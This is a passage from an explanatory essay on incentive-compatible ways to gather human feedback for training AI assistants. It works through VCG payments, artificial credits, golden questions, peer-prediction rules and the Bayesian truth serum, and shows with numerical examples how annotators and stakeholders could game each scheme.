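3. Estimate each household's costs from its own answers only.
4. Choose the plan with the lowest total estimated cost.
5. Pay each household the lowest cost at which the others could have met the target without it, minus their cost under the chosen plan.

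The money flows the other way here, because households are providing a service. Suppose the grid needs 6 kWh. Saving a kWh costs each household c dollars times the square of the amount, with c equal to 0.1 for the first household and 0.2 for two others. The table compares VCG with a pay-as-bid rule, which pays each household whatever it says its costs are:

| What the first household reports for c | It saves | Real cost | VCG payment | VCG profit | Pay-as-bid profit |
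|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the truth) | 3 kWh | $0.90 | $2.70 | $1.80 | $0.00 |
| 0.2 (a lie) | 2 kWh | $0.40 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $0.40 |

If the grid operator knew everyone's reported costs exactly, no lie would pay. He only has estimates, however, and an honest household's estimate may be slightly wrong in a way that a lie would correct. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most a constant times

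d √(log(1/δ)/K)

where d is the number of features that determine a household's costs, ignoring some logarithms. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound. An honest household can also lose money by taking part, but by no more than the same amount.

The constant in the bound is large enough to matter. With five features, costs of at most $1 and 95% confidence, the full formula can give a bound of about $1.40 after 1,000 comparisons per household, which is more than any household's total cost. Reducing the bound to $0.10 can take more than 300,000 comparisons.

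The method did much better in simulations. Landolt and colleagues invented households with cost parameters between 0.1 and 0.5 and had one of them answer as if its parameters were higher or lower. The figures show its largest gain over repeated runs, with 1,000 comparisons per household:

| Change in reported costs | Pay-as-bid | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
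| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

With VCG, lying made little difference, although a household could gain from it when there were few comparisons. The tests covered only these four lies, so a household that searched for the best lie might gain more.

They also designed a version for repeated use, in which the operator alternates between asking questions and carrying out plans. Each plan runs longer than the last. With 60 questions in each round, the first plan runs for 50 periods and the fourth for 100. The payments for answering are fixed and the answers don't affect which questions come next, so nobody can profit by steering the questions. Over T periods, the total gain from lying grows no faster than T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. If the scheme runs eight times as long, the bound on the total gain quadruples and the bound on the average gain per period halves.

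### Putting a preference into dollars

VCG payments work only if people can weigh the outcome against money. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), advertisers shape a model's replies. A maker of kitchen appliances might want a mention when a user asks how to bake cookies, and it can estimate how many sales that would bring. A patient who wants direct answers has no similar estimate to base a payment on.

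Comparisons alone don't tell us how much a preference is worth in money. A utility gap of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model could be worth 50 cents or $50 to a patient. Landolt and colleagues suggest including payments in some of the comparisons. If she chooses equally often between a direct version and a cautious version with $2 added, directness is worth $2 to her. In the simplest form they analyse, the two options differ only in the money. Most people would presumably take the extra money every time, so we would learn little about how consistently they choose between harder options.

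Even an accurate figure in dollars would reflect people's wealth as well as their preferences. Suppose direct answers from an assistant are worth 10 units of welfare to a poor patient, and a dollar is worth 2 units to her, so she would pay up to $5 for them. A cautious assistant is worth only 4 units to a wealthy resident, but a dollar is worth half a unit to him, so he would pay up to $8. If both tell the truth, the assistant will be cautious and he will pay $5, although the patient loses more welfare than he gains.

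The operator could correct for this by multiplying each bid by a weight that he sets before anyone bids. If the weights are 2 for the patient and 0.5 for the resident, her $5 counts as 10 and his $8 counts as 4. She wins and pays $2, the bid that would have tied with his after weighting. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences for the assistant, but everyone now has a reason to appear poor, so the operator would need reliable information about incomes. He would also have to decide how much a dollar is worth to each person.

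*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging annotators for the harm their reports do to others, and suggests that companies such as OpenAI could do this through negative payments. But a hired annotator who doesn't care how the model behaves can avoid every charge by truthfully reporting that she is indifferent, and the company would then learn nothing from her about the replies.

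These problems matter less when the participants are a few organisations. Hospitals that share a model and its costs, for example, have budgets and already decide what software is worth to them. In a public consultation, charging people may be illegal or seem like selling votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are "often impractical in real-world applications", which is one reason they designed a method without payments.

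### Who gets the money

In the first example the operator collected $3. Giving this to the patient, to compensate her for not getting the version she wanted, would encourage her to exaggerate. If she expected the money, she would claim that A was worth $6.90 instead of $5. Version B would still win, but the pharmacist's charge would rise to $2.90 and the doctor's to $3.90, so the patient would receive $6.80. Sharing the money equally would also encourage her to exaggerate, since her third would rise from $1 to about $2.27.

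This problem arises for anything that people can't be excluded from, such as the behaviour of a shared assistant. Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, cite classic theorems showing that no mechanism for such goods can be strategyproof, always choose the best outcome and exactly balance its budget at once. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) cites a mechanism by Athey and Segal that chooses efficiently and balances the budget if the operator settles for a truthful equilibrium, which is a weaker standard than strategyproofness.

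If the operator keeps the money, he benefits from disagreement. He collects $6.80 when the two versions are almost tied and nothing when the patient values A at only $1. He would therefore have a reason to ask about divisive topics. He could instead give the money to a cause unrelated to the assistant, provided that no respondent cares about it.

VCG payments may also fail to cover the cost of training. If 600 people value B at $1 each and 400 value A at $1 each, no single report changes the result, so nobody pays. An operator who is buying something can run a deficit. In the electricity example, he would pay the three households a total of $4.80 for savings that cost them $1.80. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge lack of budget balance as a limitation of their method.

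### Allies and false names

Two people who want the same outcome can avoid paying for it. If the pharmacist and the doctor each claim that B is worth $6, B wins by 12 to 5. B would still have won if either one had been absent, so neither pays anything, and together they save $3.

People on the losing side can do this too. Suppose a second patient values A at $1, so B wins by 7 to 6 if everyone reports honestly. If both patients claim $8, A wins by 16 to 7 and neither pays. Unlike the partners in the earlier vote trade, neither patient gains by reporting honestly instead, so the agreement doesn't need much trust.

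The first patient could do the same alone by registering a second account. *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions* (Sanghvi and Parkes, 2004) describes this weakness to false names as a known problem with VCG. A limit on claims would help a little. If nobody could claim more than $5, her two accounts would pay $2 each, but she would still gain $1 because A is worth $5 to her. Checking identities would stop the second account but not the agreement between two real patients.

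Collusion is one reason VCG is used less than its theoretical appeal would suggest. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* goes further and argues that keeping VCG's incentive for truthful reporting while compromising on its other problems has limited practical value.

### Equal budgets of credits

One way to stop people from buying influence with their wealth is to give everyone the same budget of artificial credits. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) describes two uses of this idea. Some business schools let students bid points for places on popular courses, and Feeding America lets food banks bid "shares" for truckloads of donated food.

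Credits don't work for a single decision. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) notes that people place no value on the credits themselves, whereas VCG relies on the payment costing them something. Suppose the operator gives the three stakeholders 10 credits each to spend on A or B. Each will spend all 10, however little they care, so the operator is in effect holding a majority vote, which B will win by 20 to 10.

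If there are many decisions, a credit spent on one can't be spent on another, so a patient who cares three times as much about medicines as about diet has a reason to bid three times as many credits on medicines. Onyeze and colleagues study this kind of strategy, in which a person divides all her real values by the same number, chosen so that her credits last until the end. Her bids then show which decisions matter most to her, but not how much she cares overall.

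With credits, truthful bidding is only approximately optimal. Suppose the patient has 7 credits left for the last decision, which she barely cares about, and the others together bid 5 against her. She should bid all 7, because unspent credits are worthless. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* shows how to turn a one-off mechanism with money into a repeated one with credits, so that the gains from lying vanish over time. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) describes an earlier result for credits as an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like √(log T/T) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000, so an operator who consults people about ten policies a year would get little protection from this result.

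The operator also has to decide how many credits to give each person. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) notes that each person's budget is usually set by their expected spending, which depends on how people's preferences are distributed. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) says that the method for converting mechanisms that use money into ones that don't requires knowing these distributions exactly, and an operator who knew them would have less need to ask people what they want.

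The mechanism of Onyeze and colleagues relies on being able to deny some people access. Their example is a telescope whose data can go to some research groups and not others. The possibility of exclusion discourages free-riding, where people hide their interest in the hope that others will spend credits on what they want. But an operator can't exclude the pharmacist from a cautious assistant that the doctor spent credits on.

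Giving everyone equal credits also loses the main advantage of VCG, which was counting how much more one person cares than another. The emergency doctor who loses four times as much as the others on every question gets the same budget as they do. Cai and colleagues discuss detecting such differences without transferring money by making people put in effort, for instance by queuing or filling in forms. For goods that go to individual buyers, they prove that the better of this approach and credits always achieves at least 1/3.8 of the highest possible net benefit, if people's values are independent. But people's ability to put in effort can be as unequal as their ability to pay. If the operator gave extra influence to everyone who attended a two-hour hearing, a retired doctor would find it easier to attend than a patient who lives two hours from the nearest clinic.

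## Paying annotators when no answer can be checked

A better voting rule won't make a hired annotator more careful if she is paid a flat fee and doesn't care about the result. The operator would rather pay her for accuracy, but on most preference questions he has no correct answer to compare hers with.

### Questions with known answers

The operator can mix in a few "golden questions", whose answers he already knows, and pay the annotator a bonus if she gets enough of them right. In the health assistant example, she might have to choose between a reply telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance and one telling them to sleep it off.

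Suppose a careful annotator answers each golden question correctly 90% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time. The last column shows how large the bonus must be to make careful work worthwhile, if it costs her $2 worth of effort per batch:

| Golden questions | Pass mark | Guessers who pass | Careful annotators who pass | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 81% | $3.57 |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 92% | $2.74 |
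| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 93% | $2.29 |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 97% | $2.17 |

To pass at least 95% of careful annotators and at most 5% of guessers, an operator needs to screen them with at least 13 questions whose answers are already known. If careful annotators got only 75% right, the operator would need about 40. The operator therefore wants questions that are easy for anyone who reads them, though annotators spend paid time on each one without providing a new answer.

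*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested the idea on 90 people recruited online. Each judged nine pairs of replies, two of them golden, and earned a bonus for getting both golden ones right. Half the participants saw real golden questions, and the other half saw "instructed" ones, which tell people what to choose. In both groups, those who got the golden questions right were also more accurate on the other seven. The real ones were better at separating good annotators from bad ones, perhaps because someone skimming the text can still notice an instruction. But with only two golden questions, a quarter of people guessing at random would have earned the bonus.

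The golden questions need to look like ordinary ones, because an annotator who can recognise them will read only those and guess the rest. Even then, they only show that she is paying attention, as do the uncontroversial repeated questions described earlier.

### Paying for agreement with a peer

Peer prediction pays an annotator according to how her answer relates to other people's answers to the same or similar questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* suggests it as a way to get honest feedback for RLHF. The simplest version pays her whenever her answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer, but this can reward her for hiding an unusual opinion.

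Paying annotators for matching a peer encourages honest answers only if each annotator thinks her own impression is the one her peer is most likely to have, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose annotators judge whether an assistant's replies are too cautious. Four in five replies strike 10% of people as too cautious, and the rest strike 60% that way, so 20% of honest verdicts are "too cautious". An annotator who finds a reply too cautious should suspect that it is one of those that 60% of people find too cautious. By Bayes' rule, she gives a 40% chance that a peer will agree with her. That is double the usual rate, but she would still match more often by saying that the reply is fine.

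The table shows her average payment under four rules if everyone else is honest:

| Payment rule | Finds it too cautious and says so | Finds it too cautious, says it is fine | Finds it fine and says so | Finds it fine, says it is too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a match | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| A match, divided by how common the answer usually is | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 1 for a match, minus 1 for matching a peer's verdict on a different reply | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
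| Bayesian truth serum (first part of the score) | 0.28 | −0.29 | 0.03 | −0.37 |

The last three rules all make honesty an annotator's best strategy, because they compare how often her answers match a peer's with how common those answers are expected to be.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each respondent for her own answer and for her prediction of how many people will give each answer. The first part of her score is

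ln(actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share for that answer)

where the average is a geometric mean. She scores well if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions:

α Σ xₖ ln(yₖ / xₖ)

Here xₖ is the actual share who gave answer k, yₖ is the share she predicted, and α sets how much predictions count. This part is zero if her prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

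The serum works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the example, those who find the reply too cautious predict that 40% of people will find it too cautious, while everyone else predicts 15%. A person who finds it too cautious therefore expects that answer to be more common than the average prediction. Someone who finds it fine expects the same of "fine". The operator doesn't need to know any of these probabilities.

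*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that the original Bayesian truth serum guarantees a truthful equilibrium only with infinitely many respondents. Later versions work with small groups, but they still ask annotators to predict other people's answers, which adds a second task to every comparison.

Experiments with the Bayesian truth serum have had encouraging results. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked about 2,000 psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the serum. In this group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. More admissions probably mean more honesty, but nobody knows the true rate. Telling participants that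 honesty would be rewarded may also have mattered more than the formula used to measure it. In an earlier experiment, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen found that online workers were more accurate when payment was combined with thinking about peers' answers, as in the serum. Most of the other incentives they tried had little effect.

### One bonus and one penalty

The third rule in the table, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, needs no predictions. It does need the questions to be interchangeable beforehand, and comparisons aren't. If people prefer reply A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. Chen and colleagues designed their payment for comparisons around this pattern:

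1. Ask the annotator to compare replies A and B.
2. Pick a third reply, C.
3. Find one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A.
4. Record each answer as 1 if the person preferred the first reply in their pair and −1 if they preferred the second.
5. Pay the annotator s × s₁ − s × s₂, where s is her answer, s₁ is the answer about C and B, and s₂ is the answer about C and A.

The annotator gets 2 if she agrees only with the first peer, −2 if she agrees only with the second, and 0 otherwise. If she prefers A to B, B is probably a weak reply and A a strong one. Other people are therefore more likely to prefer C to B than C to A, so she should expect to agree with the first peer more often than with the second.

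Suppose an honest answer agrees with the first peer 65% of the time and with the second 35% of the time. The average payment is twice the difference:

| What the annotator does | What her peers do | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Tell the truth | 0.6 |
| Reports the opposite | Tell the truth | −0.6 |
| Flips a coin | Tell the truth | 0 |
| Always picks the first reply | Always pick the first reply | 0 |
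| Reports the opposite | Report the opposite | 0.6 |

Annotators earn as much when they all report the opposite of their true answers as when they all tell the truth. But it is hard to see why they would settle on doing this, and a few golden questions, whose answers are already known, would expose them.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no essentially different payment works in every case where an honest answer agrees with the first peer more often than with the second. The operator can only rescale the payment or add an amount that doesn't depend on the annotator's own answer. The operator also has to make sure that suitable peers exist, which can require collecting up to six times as many comparisons.

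People who answer honestly may earn much less than 0.6 in practice. The example assumes nearly perfect agreement, since the figures would be only 67% and 33% even if everyone ranked the three replies identically. Chen and colleagues calculated what people would have earned in an existing dataset of 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, averaging each person's payment over 100 random draws. People ranking honestly would have earned 0.138 on average, which corresponds to about 53% and 47%. Still, 78.5% of them would have received a positive payment, compared with about half of those answering at random.

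The main test used 249 women of similar age and background, because the theory assumes that annotators are alike. The results were much the same, and 76.3% of the women received a positive payment. The payment seems to work even when the theory's assumptions don't fully hold, since only 69% of the sets of three sushi types in this group had the strong form of transitivity that the proof requires.

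Chen and colleagues also adapted the payment to social networks, where friends tend to be more alike than strangers. They used data on 1,892 users of Last.fm, a music service. A user reports whether she listens to an artist. She gets a bonus if her answer matches a friend's and a penalty if it matches a stranger's. Honest answers about Lady Gaga would have earned 0.37 on average, and random ones almost nothing. Honest answers about the Beatles would have earned only 0.14.

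Nobody in either dataset was answering to earn these payments, so the tests show that honest answers would have earned people more, but not that offering the payments would lead them to answer honestly.

The theory also assumes that forming an opinion takes no effort. Suppose an annotator needs 5 cents to make up for the effort of reading two replies carefully, and the operator pays a fixed number of cents per unit of score. With the sushi figures, the operator must pay at least 36 cents per unit to make reading better for the annotator than flipping a coin. If he also adds two units to every payment so that nobody can owe him money, each comparison costs him about 78 cents. He can spend less by adding up bonuses and penalties over many comparisons and paying the net amount.

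In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, a method meant to encourage both effort and honesty. They list three properties it should have, including that annotators shouldn't be able to settle on answering without reading. But in the abstract they say only that they "hope to prove" these properties, and no proof appears to have followed, so an operator shouldn't rely on the method yet.

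### When everyone picks the longer reply

Annotators who all give the same answer earn nothing under Chen and colleagues' rule, but they could still coordinate in other ways. Gao and colleagues point out that people can often notice simple features of an item without studying it, such as an essay's length or number of spelling mistakes. If everyone reports the same feature instead of judging the item, their answers will agree.

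Annotators could defeat the bonus and penalty by all picking the longer reply. They would then agree perfectly on the order of any three replies, so each would earn 0.67 on average, more than the 0.6 for honest answers in the example and nearly five times the sushi figure. They also wouldn't have to read the replies. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because in their model an annotator learns only which reply in a pair she prefers.

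Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that pays people only according to one another's reports and doesn't depend on knowing how those reports are distributed. If careful evaluation takes effort, there are always situations in which everyone would be better off reporting something easy and irrelevant.

A 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that people paid through peer prediction can learn to coordinate on answers that carry no information. Participants in a repeated online game did this under peer prediction, but most told the truth without it. Honesty was no harder than lying in the game, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people need to be paid to make an effort.

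Gao and colleagues recommend checking some answers against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who marks a sample of student essays. The operator pays for agreement with the evaluator when he checks, and a fixed amount when he doesn't. Suppose agreement earns $1, careful reading costs 5 cents, a careful annotator agrees with the evaluator 85% of the time, and someone who picks the longer reply agrees 55% of the time. If he checks a share p of the answers, careful work is worthwhile when

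p × (0.85 − 0.55) × $1 > $0.05

which means checking about 17% of them. This holds whatever the other annotators do, so careful, honest work is a dominant strategy and not merely an equilibrium.

The operator needs more checks if he also pays annotators for agreeing with each other. Suppose he pays $1 for each unchecked answer that matches a peer's, and two careful annotators match 75% of the time. Annotators who all pick the longer reply match every time, so he has to check about 55% of the answers to make careful work pay as well as picking the longer reply. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction methods they examined never reduces the number of checks needed to make careful work pay equally well.

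Their comparison counts only the checks, not what the operator pays the annotators. It also requires an evaluator whose answers are a suitable standard. A senior pharmacist could check whether annotators spot dangerous advice. But if the question is how cautious people want the assistant to be, paying annotators to agree with her would only teach them to guess what she wants.

### Annotators who want more than the average

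Under most peer-prediction rules, honest answers earn the highest score on average, but this encourages honesty only if an annotator values each extra point equally. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often pay a bonus only to people who score above a threshold. In the example with the cautious replies, a match on "too cautious" earns 5 under the second rule, because annotators usually give that answer 20% of the time. If the bonus requires a score of 5, an honest annotator gets it 8% of the time, while one who always says "too cautious" gets it 20%. Someone who dislikes risk may also prefer a false answer that pays less on average but more predictably.

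Zhang and colleagues want rules under which an honest annotator is at least as likely to reach any given score as she would be with any other strategy. They call this **stochastically dominant** truthfulness. Honesty is then best for any annotator who prefers higher scores, whatever her attitude to risk.

A simple way to achieve this is to have the score set the annotator's chance of winning a fixed prize. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a score of −2 could give no chance of winning, 0 a 50% chance and 2 a certain win. Honest answers would then win 65% of the time, constant answers 50% and opposite answers 35%. With only one prize, an annotator can do no better than maximise her chance of winning it.

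The lottery makes pay depend more on luck. If the operator averages an annotator's score over 100 comparisons and then holds one draw, the draw adds over ten times as much variation as the score already had. Zhang and colleagues reduce the added variation by splitting the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results.

They also propose enforced agreement, a method for questions with two possible answers. The operator decides in advance how many times each answer should appear on an annotator's sheet, and pays her for answers that match a peer's. If he sets five of each for ten questions and she says "fine" seven times, he changes two of those seven answers at random before scoring them. She can't gain by giving the popular answer too often, because he will change the excess. In their tests with two possible answers, enforced agreement usually reflected effort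 better than the other stochastically dominant methods. With three or more answers, it is truthful only on average.

All of this assumes that the peer is honest, so it doesn't stop annotators from agreeing to pick the longer reply. People may also misunderstand the payment, as many did with the randomly drawn prices and scoring rules described earlier. A rule that changes their answers at random will need explaining.

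### Does paying for agreement punish honest minorities?

Paying annotators only for matching each other's answers gives those with a minority opinion a reason to hide it. The annotator who finds a reply too cautious earns 0.40 if she says so and 0.60 if she pretends to agree with the majority. The other three rules in the table pay her more for an honest answer than they pay someone in the majority, because a match on a rare answer is stronger evidence that both annotators read the reply.

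But these rules protect an honest annotator only if her opinion makes her think that others are more likely to share it. This condition fails when she knows that she belongs to a group with different preferences. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the latest technology while others want something cheap and easy to use. A technology enthusiast whose pay depends on the answers of two buyers from the other group may earn more by lying.

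Suppose a quarter of the annotators are rural, live far from a clinic, and rank replies in the opposite order from the urban annotators. Within each group, an honest answer agrees with the first peer 65% of the time and with the second 35% of the time. Between groups, these figures are reversed. A rural annotator who tells the truth will therefore agree with the first peer 42.5% of the time and with the second 57.5% of the time. She loses 0.3 on average by telling the truth and gains 0.3 by reporting the opposite, while an urban annotator gains 0.3 by telling the truth. If the rural annotators lie or leave, the operator's data will show a consensus that doesn't exist.

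The Bayesian truth serum wouldn't penalise them in this case, but it wouldn't reward them for answering truthfully either. If everyone knows that the split is 75 to 25, both answers are exactly as common as people predict, so the first part of a person's score is zero whichever answer they give.

The operator could compare rural annotators only with one another, much as the Last.fm version compares friends. Honest answers would then earn 0.6 again. But the operator would first have to know which differences between annotators matter, and people could claim to belong to whichever group paid best.

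The sushi data suggest that ordinary differences in taste matter less. About a fifth of people would have earned nothing or lost money by answering honestly, but with 100 draws each, chance alone could explain most of these cases.

### Weighting people by their track record

Operators can also reward good work with influence, by giving more weight to people who have been reliable in the past. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* designs a rule for workers who want as much weight as possible. In its main example, each worker reports the probability that a road is congested, and sensors later show whether it was. The platform then multiplies her weight by

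1 − α × (her report − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α sets how quickly weights change.

Reducing a worker's weight according to her squared error rewards honesty. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion. Her expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.28 if she reports 0.8, so she keeps more weight by reporting honestly. A cruder rule can reward exaggeration. If it gave full weight for an error of up to 0.2, half weight for an error of up to 0.5 and none beyond that, she would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

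Over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With 50 workers and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.42 per round, which guarantees very little, since always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.25 per round. After 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.04 per round. The proof of truthfulness also concerns a worker's own weight, but her influence depends on her share of the total weight.

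The rule doesn't apply to preferences, because no sensor can check them. When platforms can't check answers this way, they often estimate workers' reliability from the answers themselves. The same paper proves that common methods of this kind aren't truthful, because a worker can look reliable by agreeing with the majority.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates item quality and worker reliability together. It uses the reliability score β described earlier, but lets it range from 1 for an ideal worker, through 0 for a guesser, to −1 for someone who deliberately reverses their answers. The algorithm estimates each worker's β from the current item scores, re-estimates the scores using the β values as weights, and repeats.

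The researchers tested the method on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces looked older. It put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. The gain may be so small because the dataset's creators had already removed bad workers using golden questions, which were pairs with a large age gap. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the method scored 69.59%, compared with 68.04% for Bradley–Terry. Its advantage grew as the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workers.

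When annotators estimate the age of a face, there is a correct answer, so disagreement usually means error. Annotators can honestly disagree about preferences, and a reliability score already penalises them for it. Allowing that score, β, to be negative adds to the harm, because the algorithm could then count a rural patient's choice of a direct answer as evidence against that answer.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for careless answers among ordinary users, who ask their own questions and so can't be given golden ones. They show each user two replies from different language models, one known to be better on average. If people who pay attention prefer the better model with probability μ (mu), a user with attentiveness η (eta) picks it with probability

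1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

The parameter η measures how attentive a user is, from 0 if she clicks at random to 1 if she always pays attention. If an attentive user has a probability μ of 0.74 of picking the better model in each comparison, she should pick it about 37 times in 50, while a user who clicks at random should pick it about 25 times. A pass mark of 31 would let through 98% of attentive users and 6% of those who click at random.

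Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each compared 50 pairs of replies, then trained a model on the answers of the most attentive 80%. In one test, filtering users this way raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 60% to 64%. Filtering made no difference when both replies in a pair came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

The main analysis assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often, but real users may differ. If the weaker model gives shorter, blunter replies, a patient who prefers them will appear careless, and the operator will discard her answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping users to account for such differences, but the operator would again need to know which groups to look for.

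### Annotators who care about the result

None of these payments removes a stakeholder's interest in how the assistant behaves. Suppose the emergency doctor takes an annotation job that pays by the bonus and penalty, with each unit of score worth 10 cents. With the 65% and 35% pattern, a false answer costs her 12 cents on average. If she believes that 100 false answers would make the assistant as cautious as she wants, and this is worth $50 to her, she will lie because each false answer is worth 50 cents to her, more than the 12 cents it costs.

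The operator could make lying unprofitable for her by raising the unit above 42 cents, but he would have to know how much she cares. VCG payments avoid this problem by charging people for their effect on the outcome, whereas a peer payment depends only on whose answers hers resemble.

Paying annotators for agreeing with one another can reward them for lying together. If most of them belong to a professional body that wants more caution, and they always choose the more cautious reply, they will agree with one another and earn at least as much as they would by being honest. A colleague who answered honestly would earn less. The operator could instead compare each member's answers with those of annotators outside the body, but a member who honestly disagreed with the outsiders would then lose money by saying so.
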